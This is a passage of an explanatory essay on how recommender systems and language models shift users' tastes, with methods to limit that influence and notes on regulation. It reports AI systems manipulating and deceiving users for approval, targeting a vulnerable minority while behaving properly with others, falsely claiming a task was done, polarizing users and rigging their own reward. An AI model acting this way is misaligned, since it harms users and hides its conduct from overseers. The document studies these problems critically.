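Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service. Showing readers an article made them more interested in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and readers' interests changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually had only one type of reader. A service can therefore raise its average score without changing anybody's mind, by losing readers who are hard to please. The researchers built both effects into the simulation, so it shows only that population-based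 training can make them larger.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, gave a Q-learning recommender a more direct way to change users' tastes. It recommended 30 posts to each simulated user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. A "strong left" user began with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10 percent chance of clicking on a post from either of the other sources. Posts from the opposing side made users more partisan, which raised their chance of clicking on posts from their own side to as much as 75 percent.

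If the recommender shows this user 30 left-wing posts, it can expect 12 clicks. Suppose eight right-wing posts are enough to bring her to the 75 percent limit. Those eight get only 0.8 clicks, but the remaining 22 left-wing posts get 16.5, for a total of 17.3. The trained recommender followed much the same strategy. It used roughly the first quarter of its recommendations to find out which side a user was on, spent the second quarter mostly on posts from the opposite side, and then recommended posts that matched the stronger taste it had created. It couldn't polarize the centrist user, so it recommended what that user already liked.

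Kasirzadeh and Evans call this *user tampering*, because the recommender alters the person who clicks rather than the rule that turns clicks into reward. They tried a crude policy that recommended at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with whichever source had done best. It earned about as much reward, yet whenever they retrained the Q-learning recommender, it learned to tamper again. A company may therefore give up very little by using a safer policy, but training for reward alone won't necessarily produce one.

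The simulation was small, and its users' reactions to opposing posts were a much simplified version of what some studies have found on social media. Both simulations show that a recommender needs no special design to exploit changes in users' tastes once it can change them. They don't show how easily a recommender can change real people.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports similar behaviour in language models trained on approval from simulated users. Within a few rounds of training, the models learned to win approval through manipulation and deception. When only 2 percent of users rewarded this behaviour, the models learned to recognize those users from their background details and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. A company that looked only at average behaviour could easily miss the manipulation.

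Other language models played the users in these experiments, and the researchers chose which weaknesses those users had, so we can't use the results to estimate how often real users would be affected. Some of the influence was also on users' beliefs rather than their tastes, a distinction that applies to popularity signals too. In one setting, users approved because the model said it had completed a task and they couldn't see that it had failed.

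### Whether ranked feeds change real people

The main field experiments on ranked feeds have measured political attitudes rather than musical taste. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta turned off Facebook's ranking algorithm for some users. According to Bocconi University, this had no measurable effect on those users' political attitudes.

An experiment on X produced a different result. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned almost 5,000 active American users to the ranked feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one increased engagement and made political opinions more conservative. These users became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation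 and immigration, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The researchers detected no effect on party identification or hostility towards the other side.

Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had little effect on people's views or on which accounts they followed. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in the chronological feed. The ranked feed therefore continued to influence users after they left it, through the accounts they had chosen to follow.

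This may explain the null result on Facebook. The people in that study had already been using a ranked feed, so turning it off couldn't show how it had affected them earlier. The similar results from turning the algorithm off on Facebook and X support this explanation, but the platforms, years and users were different, and Facebook's algorithm may have had less effect. The researchers studying X also didn't randomize which feed people had been using beforehand, so those who switched the algorithm on may have been easier to influence than those who switched it off.

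The experiment on X gives good evidence that a ranked feed can change attitudes, but it doesn't test Russell's explanation that changing users is itself profitable. X's algorithm may have promoted conservative activists because users' existing tastes led them to click on those posts, and the change in opinion may have been a side effect that earned the company nothing. Under the definition in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, there would still be an influence incentive if every ranking that maximized clicks changed opinions in this way, even if the change itself wasn't profitable.

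To test that claim, a platform could train two versions of its recommender on the same data, one to maximize the next click and the other to maximize clicks over several months. It would give each version to separate communities, so that users of one version didn't see popularity signals produced by users of the other. If the long-horizon version changed people's tastes more, and they clicked more afterwards because of the change, that would be evidence for Russell's claim. The platform would also have to measure tastes outside its own feed, since a rise in clicks could instead mean that the long-horizon version was better at finding what people already liked.

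## Ways to limit influence on taste or ask permission for it

A platform can try to limit its influence on people's tastes without first running a large experiment. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose that a company estimate how a new recommender would change users' tastes before releasing it, and train the recommender to change them less. The method needs only records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose.

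### Penalizing shifts in taste

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a model on the records to estimate each user's tastes and how the next list of items will change them. Nobody can observe tastes directly, so the model learns by predicting choices.
2. Use the model to simulate the same users with the new recommender.
3. Simulate them again with a recommender that picks items at random. Carroll and colleagues call the resulting changes "natural preference shifts".
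4. Train the new recommender to choose items that score well by three sets of tastes.

If $v(x, u)$ is the value of item $x$ to someone with tastes $u$, the score of the item chosen at step $t$ is

$$v(x_t, u_t) + \nu_1\, v(x_t, u_0) + \nu_2\, v(x_t, u_t^{\text{random}})$$

Here $u_t$ stands for the person's tastes at time $t$, $u_0$ for her initial tastes, and $u_t^{\text{random}}$ for the tastes she would have had at time $t$ under random recommendations. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set the strength of the penalty.

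Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose choices were more predictable when their tastes lay in certain regions, so a recommender could gain by shifting their tastes there. The table shows the average total value of what users chose, with all three terms weighted equally.

| Tastes used to judge the items | One step ahead, no penalty | Far ahead, no penalty | One step ahead, penalty | Far ahead, penalty |
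|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those users had at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Those they started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have had under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| All three together | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the far-sighted recommender pushed users into one narrow region of taste. Users valued the items they chose, but judged by their starting tastes, those items had slightly negative value. The penalty largely prevented this, but it also reduced the value users got, judged by their tastes at the time, by about 30 percent, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, but a company that earns money from engagement might disagree.

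The bottom row is weak evidence that the penalty made anyone better off, because it adds up the terms that the penalized recommender was trained to increase. It does show that the training worked. The training also worked when the recommender trained only against the learned model of users. Judged by the simulated users' true tastes, the total in that case was 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it.

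The method would be harder to apply to real users. It assumes that the designer knows roughly how tastes turn into choices, and a company can check its model of that process only against choices. If the model counts the effect of a forged popularity chart as liking, the penalty will preserve that effect.

### Choosing the baseline

Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare a user with someone who could see and absorb the whole catalogue, and they use random recommendations as a stand-in. In their simulation, random recommendations also shifted users' tastes, towards the opposite region from the one the trained recommenders favoured.

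What counts as natural also depends on the catalogue. Take the niche fan again, who values niche songs at 6 and hits at 2, but niche songs at 1 and hits at 8 once a hit has converted her. Under random recommendations, her taste depends on the last song she heard. If a share $h$ of the catalogue consists of hits, then by her "natural" taste a hit is worth $8h + 2(1-h)$ on average, and a niche song $h + 6(1-h)$. With equal weights, the totals for a service that keeps her as a hit fan or a niche fan are

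$$\text{hit: } 8 + 2 + (2 + 6h) \qquad \text{niche song: } 6 + 6 + (6 - 5h)$$

The first is larger once $h$ exceeds 6/11, so the penalized service still converts her if hits make up more than about 55 percent of the catalogue. Record labels could raise the share above that threshold by uploading more hits.

Other baselines give different estimates of a service's influence. If the listener who saw the false chart had never opened the music service, she would have heard none of the fifty songs, so her love of any of them would count as the service's influence. If she had used the service with the download counts hidden, she would have chosen by the names of bands and songs, as visitors in Music Lab's independent condition did. On a social network, even a chronological feed can reflect earlier ranking, because it still contains the accounts that a ranked feed led people to follow, as on X. In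 every case, earlier charts have already shaped people's tastes and what is on offer.

We can choose a baseline that isolates the influence somebody objects to. If the complaint is that a chart was forged, we should compare it with an accurate chart. If the complaint is that a service favours songs with low royalties, we should compare it with one that ignores royalties. Neither comparison requires knowing what the listener would have loved in a world without charts, which we probably can't find out.

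### Questions that the system can't rig

A system that learns what people want while serving them has an incentive to influence what it learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give the example of a child who will take up whichever career a parent recommends. Banking earns a reward of 10 and medicine only 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can determine the recommendation by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *riggable*.

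Let $h$ be a complete history of what the system did and saw, and $e(h)$ the average of the reward functions it might settle on after that history. The process is *unriggable* if

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\, e(h) \quad \text{is the same for every policy } \pi$$

An unriggable process prevents the system from pushing the expected answer in either direction, but the system can still change the answer in individual cases. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Wins for white and black are still each rewarded half the time, so the process is unriggable, but the program will make the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

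The stronger condition is that the process be *uninfluenceable*, which means the right reward function must be a fact about the world that the system's actions can reveal but not change. Suppose a system is told to maximize whatever someone writes on a note an hour from now. This instruction fails the condition, because the system can write the note itself. If the system is instead told to maximize what that person would have written had nobody switched it on, the condition is met, because forging the note gains it nothing.

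Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example in a small grid world, where each move subtracts 0.1 points. When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary learner avoided them and went for the banker's money. Until it asked a parent, its reward estimate included half of the banker's reward. By that estimate it earned 4.9 points, but under the correct reward function it earned −0.1. A learner that used the counterfactual question fetched the doctor's stethoscope and earned 0.9.

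A music service could aim to recommend the songs a listener would have wanted this month without the service. It would then gain nothing by shifting her taste toward hits. But it can't observe what she would have wanted, so it has to predict it, and choosing a baseline for that prediction is difficult. The protection also limits the listener, because the service can't simply take her word for it when her taste changes. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

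### Why ignoring influence doesn't prevent it

A song can earn reward in two ways: the listener may enjoy it, or it may change her taste so that later songs earn more. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, train a system to count only the first. It scores each action $a$ as if the person's tastes, $Z$, would develop as they would have after a default action $\bar{a}$:

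$$\text{score}(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,U(a, Z_{\bar{a}})\,\big]$$

In the simplest test, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short path is worth 10, but a person is standing on it. The long path is worth 1. An ordinary agent shoves the person into the river and takes the short path. The new objective scores every plan as though the person will stay put, so the agent gains nothing by shoving and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path. Similarly, a music service with this objective has no reason to turn a listener into a fan of hits, but it can respond if a friend does.

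Farquhar and colleagues say this makes a system safe only if people's tastes are *stable*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box that opens when someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. Taste in music doesn't seem stable, because mere exposure can change it.

They tested the new objective in the simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues had built, and it slowed the drift in readers' interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy. But interests drifted even when the service recommended articles at random, and they drifted faster when readers saw the same topic more often, as happens when recommendations are accurate. Krueger and colleagues had suggested regularly moving each learner to a different group of users. This reduced drift at first but increased it by the end, because the learners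 had become more accurate.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, since they already withstand pressure from many sides. The experiment on X gives a reason to doubt this, because seven weeks of a ranked feed changed some political opinions. A designer who cares about the change, and not only about whether the system has an incentive to cause it, has to measure the change, as the penalty method does.

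### Asking which tastes people want

All of these methods treat a change of taste as something to avoid, but people often want their tastes to change. Ashton and Franklin (2022) object to penalties and path-specific objectives for this reason in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he misses out on many dishes. A recommender that protected his present taste would never help him change it.

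A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have or how they may be changed. Frankfurt's second-order desires are of the first kind. As an example of the second, someone may welcome persuasion by a friend but not by a faked popularity chart. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system that could predict a recommendation's effect should ask permission before making it, much as a film classification warns viewers what a film contains. The system could also tell users what it has inferred about them, so that someone listed as loving 1970s musicals could confirm this or say that last weekend's viewing was an exception.

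Ashton and Franklin's paper proposes an approach but doesn't test it, and each part would be difficult to carry out. A short-video service can't ask about every video, but a service could ask about a trend. For example, a music service could tell a listener that hits have gone from a tenth of her music to most of it, and ask whether she minds. But her answer may depend on when the service asks. After a month of hits she may be happy with them, so a service that chooses when to ask can influence the answer, which makes the process riggable. Ashton and Franklin also accept that a system could change someone's meta-preferences first and then obey them. They think meta-preferences are steadier than ordinary preferences, which would slow this down, but nobody knows by how much.

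Franklin and colleagues argue that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. For example, a listener who feels only faintly that she ought to like jazz may not want a service to replace her morning song with jazz.

### Ranking by what people say they want

Asking people about single posts is easier than asking them about their future selves. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed 806 Twitter users about individual posts in February 2023. A browser extension collected the ten posts that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each person first, along with the ten latest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the posts in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see posts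 like it.

Twitter users rated the algorithm's selection only slightly higher than the chronological one (0.06 standard deviations), and they rated its selection of political posts lower (0.18). The posts it selected also expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24). In Twitter's own tests, people had spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so time spent was a poor guide to what they said they wanted, at least for politics.

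Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the same twenty or so posts, scoring each post 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and keeping the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but almost all of the drop in partisanship came from showing fewer posts from the other political side. The feed also removed hostility towards the reader's own side but left hostility towards the other side about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without such hostility, the feed contained much less of it and didn't show readers extra posts from their own side.

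Nobody used the third feed, and about half of the posts available for it came from the engagement algorithm. A platform with millions of posts might find polite ones from the other side that users would welcome. Popularity signals can also shape the preferences people state. The listener who saw the false chart would say in any survey that she wants song A. Although surveys are a good way to identify clicks that people regret, they are a poor way to detect influence on tastes that people have come to endorse.

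Platforms seldom have such answers anyway. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* reports on a 2024 workshop of 18 people with experience at major platforms or in research. They saw much unrealized potential in signals such as surveys but named the quantity and quality of the data as barriers.

### Controls and how many people use them

Users can also tell a system what they want without waiting for a survey. The older controls are buttons, which have little effect. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* used data that 22,722 volunteers shared about their use of YouTube. Engadget reported that "don't recommend channel" prevented 43 percent of unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history prevented 29 percent, "dislike" prevented 12 percent, and "not interested" prevented 11 percent.

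Language models allow finer requests. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, let people type what they want, such as films with the mood of *Her* that aren't about AI. A language model judges in advance how well items fit many sample requests, and a faster model learns to imitate its judgements. The recommender then adds the result to its usual score:

$$\text{score} = \text{usual score} + w \times \text{fit to the request}$$

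In a study with 19 users of the film site Letterboxd, this increased people's sense of control and their satisfaction without reducing engagement. How much control they have depends on $w$. In the earlier example, a music service scored song A at 1.8 and song B at 0.1. If the listener asks for bands she hasn't heard, and B fits that request perfectly while A doesn't fit at all, she gets B only if $w$ is above 1.7. A company could offer the request box but set $w$ at 0.5, and she would still get A.

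*Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test, which Meta ran for several months with adult users in the United States and Canada. When a user complained about a post, a language model offered specific reasons to choose from, such as the topic or the style. It kept a written profile of the answers and used it to remove or reorder later posts. People picked these reasons about three times as often as fixed ones such as "spam". Dislikes fell by 2.74 percent and dismissed posts by 1.70 percent. Offering the new reasons without acting on them produced neither improvement.

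For every thousand posts that users disliked before, they would now dislike about 973. The effect on people who used the controls may have been much larger, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that few people give such feedback and that the rest mostly get the ordinary ranking. *Beyond Centralization* (2026) describes a 53-day trial of a user-controlled recommender in which enthusiasts, by contrast, made 248 changes to their settings. They still clicked more on standard recommendations than on a more varied list, though they valued having the choice.

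The company also decides what users can ask for through the controls. Bell (2026) reported in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that Instagram had extended its topic controls to the main feed, but that users couldn't ask for more posts from the accounts they follow.

### Users who push back

People who lack good controls can use their clicks instead. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports that 32 of 100 surveyed users of recommendation platforms had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what other people saw. Some do this in organized campaigns to promote creators they believe an algorithm suppresses.

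Fedorova and colleagues analysed when users who like popular items can improve recommendations for a minority with niche tastes. If a recommender learns only the strongest patterns in its data, it will recommend popular items to everyone. When some of the majority also click on a niche item, the minority's taste can become a strong enough pattern for the system to learn, and the minority gets better recommendations. If they click too much, the system mistakes them for members of the minority. In a simulation with data from the book site Goodreads, such a campaign considerably improved recommendations for the niche readers it targeted and hardly affected overall accuracy. However, it required 80 percent of the readers who mainly liked popular books to take part, which no real campaign is likely to achieve.

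These campaigns benefit a platform that measures engagement, because protesters click more. But their clicks no longer show what they like, so a service that can't distinguish protest from enthusiasm will learn a taste that nobody has.

Other users may try to protect their opinions. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model someone who clicks less whenever her opinion moves too far from where it began. Suppose her original opinion is 0 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the platform always recommends content at 1. Each time she clicks, her new opinion is a weighted average of her original opinion (0.5), her latest opinion (0.2) and the recommendation (0.3). If she always clicks, her opinion settles at 0.375. If she then stops, it falls to 0.11 after one step and 0.03 after two.

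The strategy works in the model partly because opinions there return to where they started, while a taste for songs she has come to love may not fade. If the recommendations and her friends' opinions stay far enough from her own, her chance of clicking also falls towards zero, so protecting her taste this way means giving up the service's recommendations. Even then, her friends keep clicking, and the opinions they form as a result still influence her.

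### Hiding, shuffling and delaying the signal

A platform can change what people see of one another's choices without changing its reward function. Instagram began testing hidden like counts in 2019, and in 2021 it let users decide whether to see them. Its head, Adam Mosseri, said at the time that hiding the counts had affected how people felt and how much they used the app far less than the company had expected. One likely reason is that Instagram's ranking algorithm still had access to the counts, so popular posts kept their exposure even when people couldn't see how many likes they had.

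Hiding counts also removes information. Ziv Epstein and colleagues (2022), in *How Many Others Have Shared This?*, showed 628 Americans a simulated news feed with or without counts. People were more likely to like and share posts with high counts, and the counts made a post's eventual popularity harder to predict, much as in Music Lab. But people who saw counts also shared more true news relative to false news, which fits the results of the Music Lab inversion. Hiding counts is a good remedy when they are forged, but it may do more harm than good when they are accurate.

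Shuffling part of a ranked list can reduce the influence of popularity on what people see. Sandeep Pandey and colleagues tested this in *Shuffling a Stacked Deck* (2005), with 962 volunteers and a website of jokes and quotations. One group saw items in order of popularity. The other group's list was also ranked by popularity, but the site inserted items that nobody had yet seen at random positions below the top twenty. The share of votes that called an item funny was about 60 percent higher in the second group. The site kept replacing old items, so trying new ones helped the good ones more than it would have in a fixed catalogue.

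Random exposure also gives a service the data it needs to correct for its own influence. Luo and colleagues suggest that platforms could use short campaigns to discover what people like. But these campaigns can also have lasting effects. In the researchers' example, the celebrities' bedtime reminders left people using the app more for weeks. An evaluation that stopped when the campaign ended would miss this.

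**Ratings** are easier to protect, because a site can ask for a person's judgement before showing anyone else's. It has to ask first, because viewers in the television experiment by Adomavicius and colleagues moved their ratings towards a prediction even when they saw it only after the episode. But people want ratings before they choose, so a site could hide the average from a random tenth of its users and calculate the displayed score from their ratings alone.

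Whether that is worth doing depends on how long an error would last. If a displayed average influences ratings as much as the predictions did in the joke experiment, and a site replaces it after each round with the average of the new ratings, a false lead of one star shrinks to 0.35 stars, then 0.12, then 0.04. The error lasts much longer if the site keeps averaging in the old ratings, or if the false score determines which items people try.

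### What the law requires and companies promise

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. Users can therefore refuse to have their past behaviour determine what they see. But the rule concerns personal data, so a platform can comply by recommending whatever is popular with other people. When TikTok introduced its version in 2023, the unprofiled feed showed videos that were popular locally and around the world.

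The option of a feed without profiling also has to be usable. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ruled that Meta had to make this option easier to find on Facebook and Instagram and stop the apps from switching back to the profiled feed.

Australia has been consulting on a similar requirement. Constantin (2026), in *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, reported Mosseri's claim that engagement can fall by half on a chronological feed and that satisfaction drops sharply. The fall in satisfaction is the more serious objection, since some users might want to engage less. But people who have used a ranked feed for years may dislike losing it partly because they are used to it, and they chose whom to follow assuming that something would sort the posts. A fairer test would start some new users on each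 kind of feed.

The EU's AI Act goes further and bans some kinds of influence. The 2021 draft that Franklin and colleagues discuss covered subliminal techniques that cause physical or psychological harm. The final law, whose bans took effect in February 2025, also covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only when a technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise make, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

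The requirement of significant harm excludes most of popularity's effects on taste. The false-chart listener was deceived into a choice she wouldn't otherwise have made, but loving the second-best song is hardly significant harm. The service that played her cheap songs when she was lonely probably wouldn't be banned either, because the separate ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers only those due to age, disability, or a person's social or economic situation, and it also requires significant harm. A law that covered these cases would also have to cover a lot of ordinary advertising.

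Companies that build chatbots have made broader promises. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model not to flatter people or encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in their genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, which is close to Frankfurt's test. The constitution also treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign of manipulation. The forged chart and the late-night playlist would fail that check, but a shuffled list would pass.

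OpenAI's Model Spec states that the assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them". In January 2026, when the company announced plans for advertising in ChatGPT, it also said that it does not optimize for time spent in the product.

These documents describe intended behaviour, but training can produce something different. OpenAI already had a rule against flattery when it relied on users' approval to release the flattering version of GPT-4o. To check such a promise, an outsider would need to know which signals go into the reward function and which measurements the company uses to decide whether to release a new version. A test for flattery would catch one known fault, but it would miss a model whose users had slowly come to prefer its way of writing and rated it highly for that.
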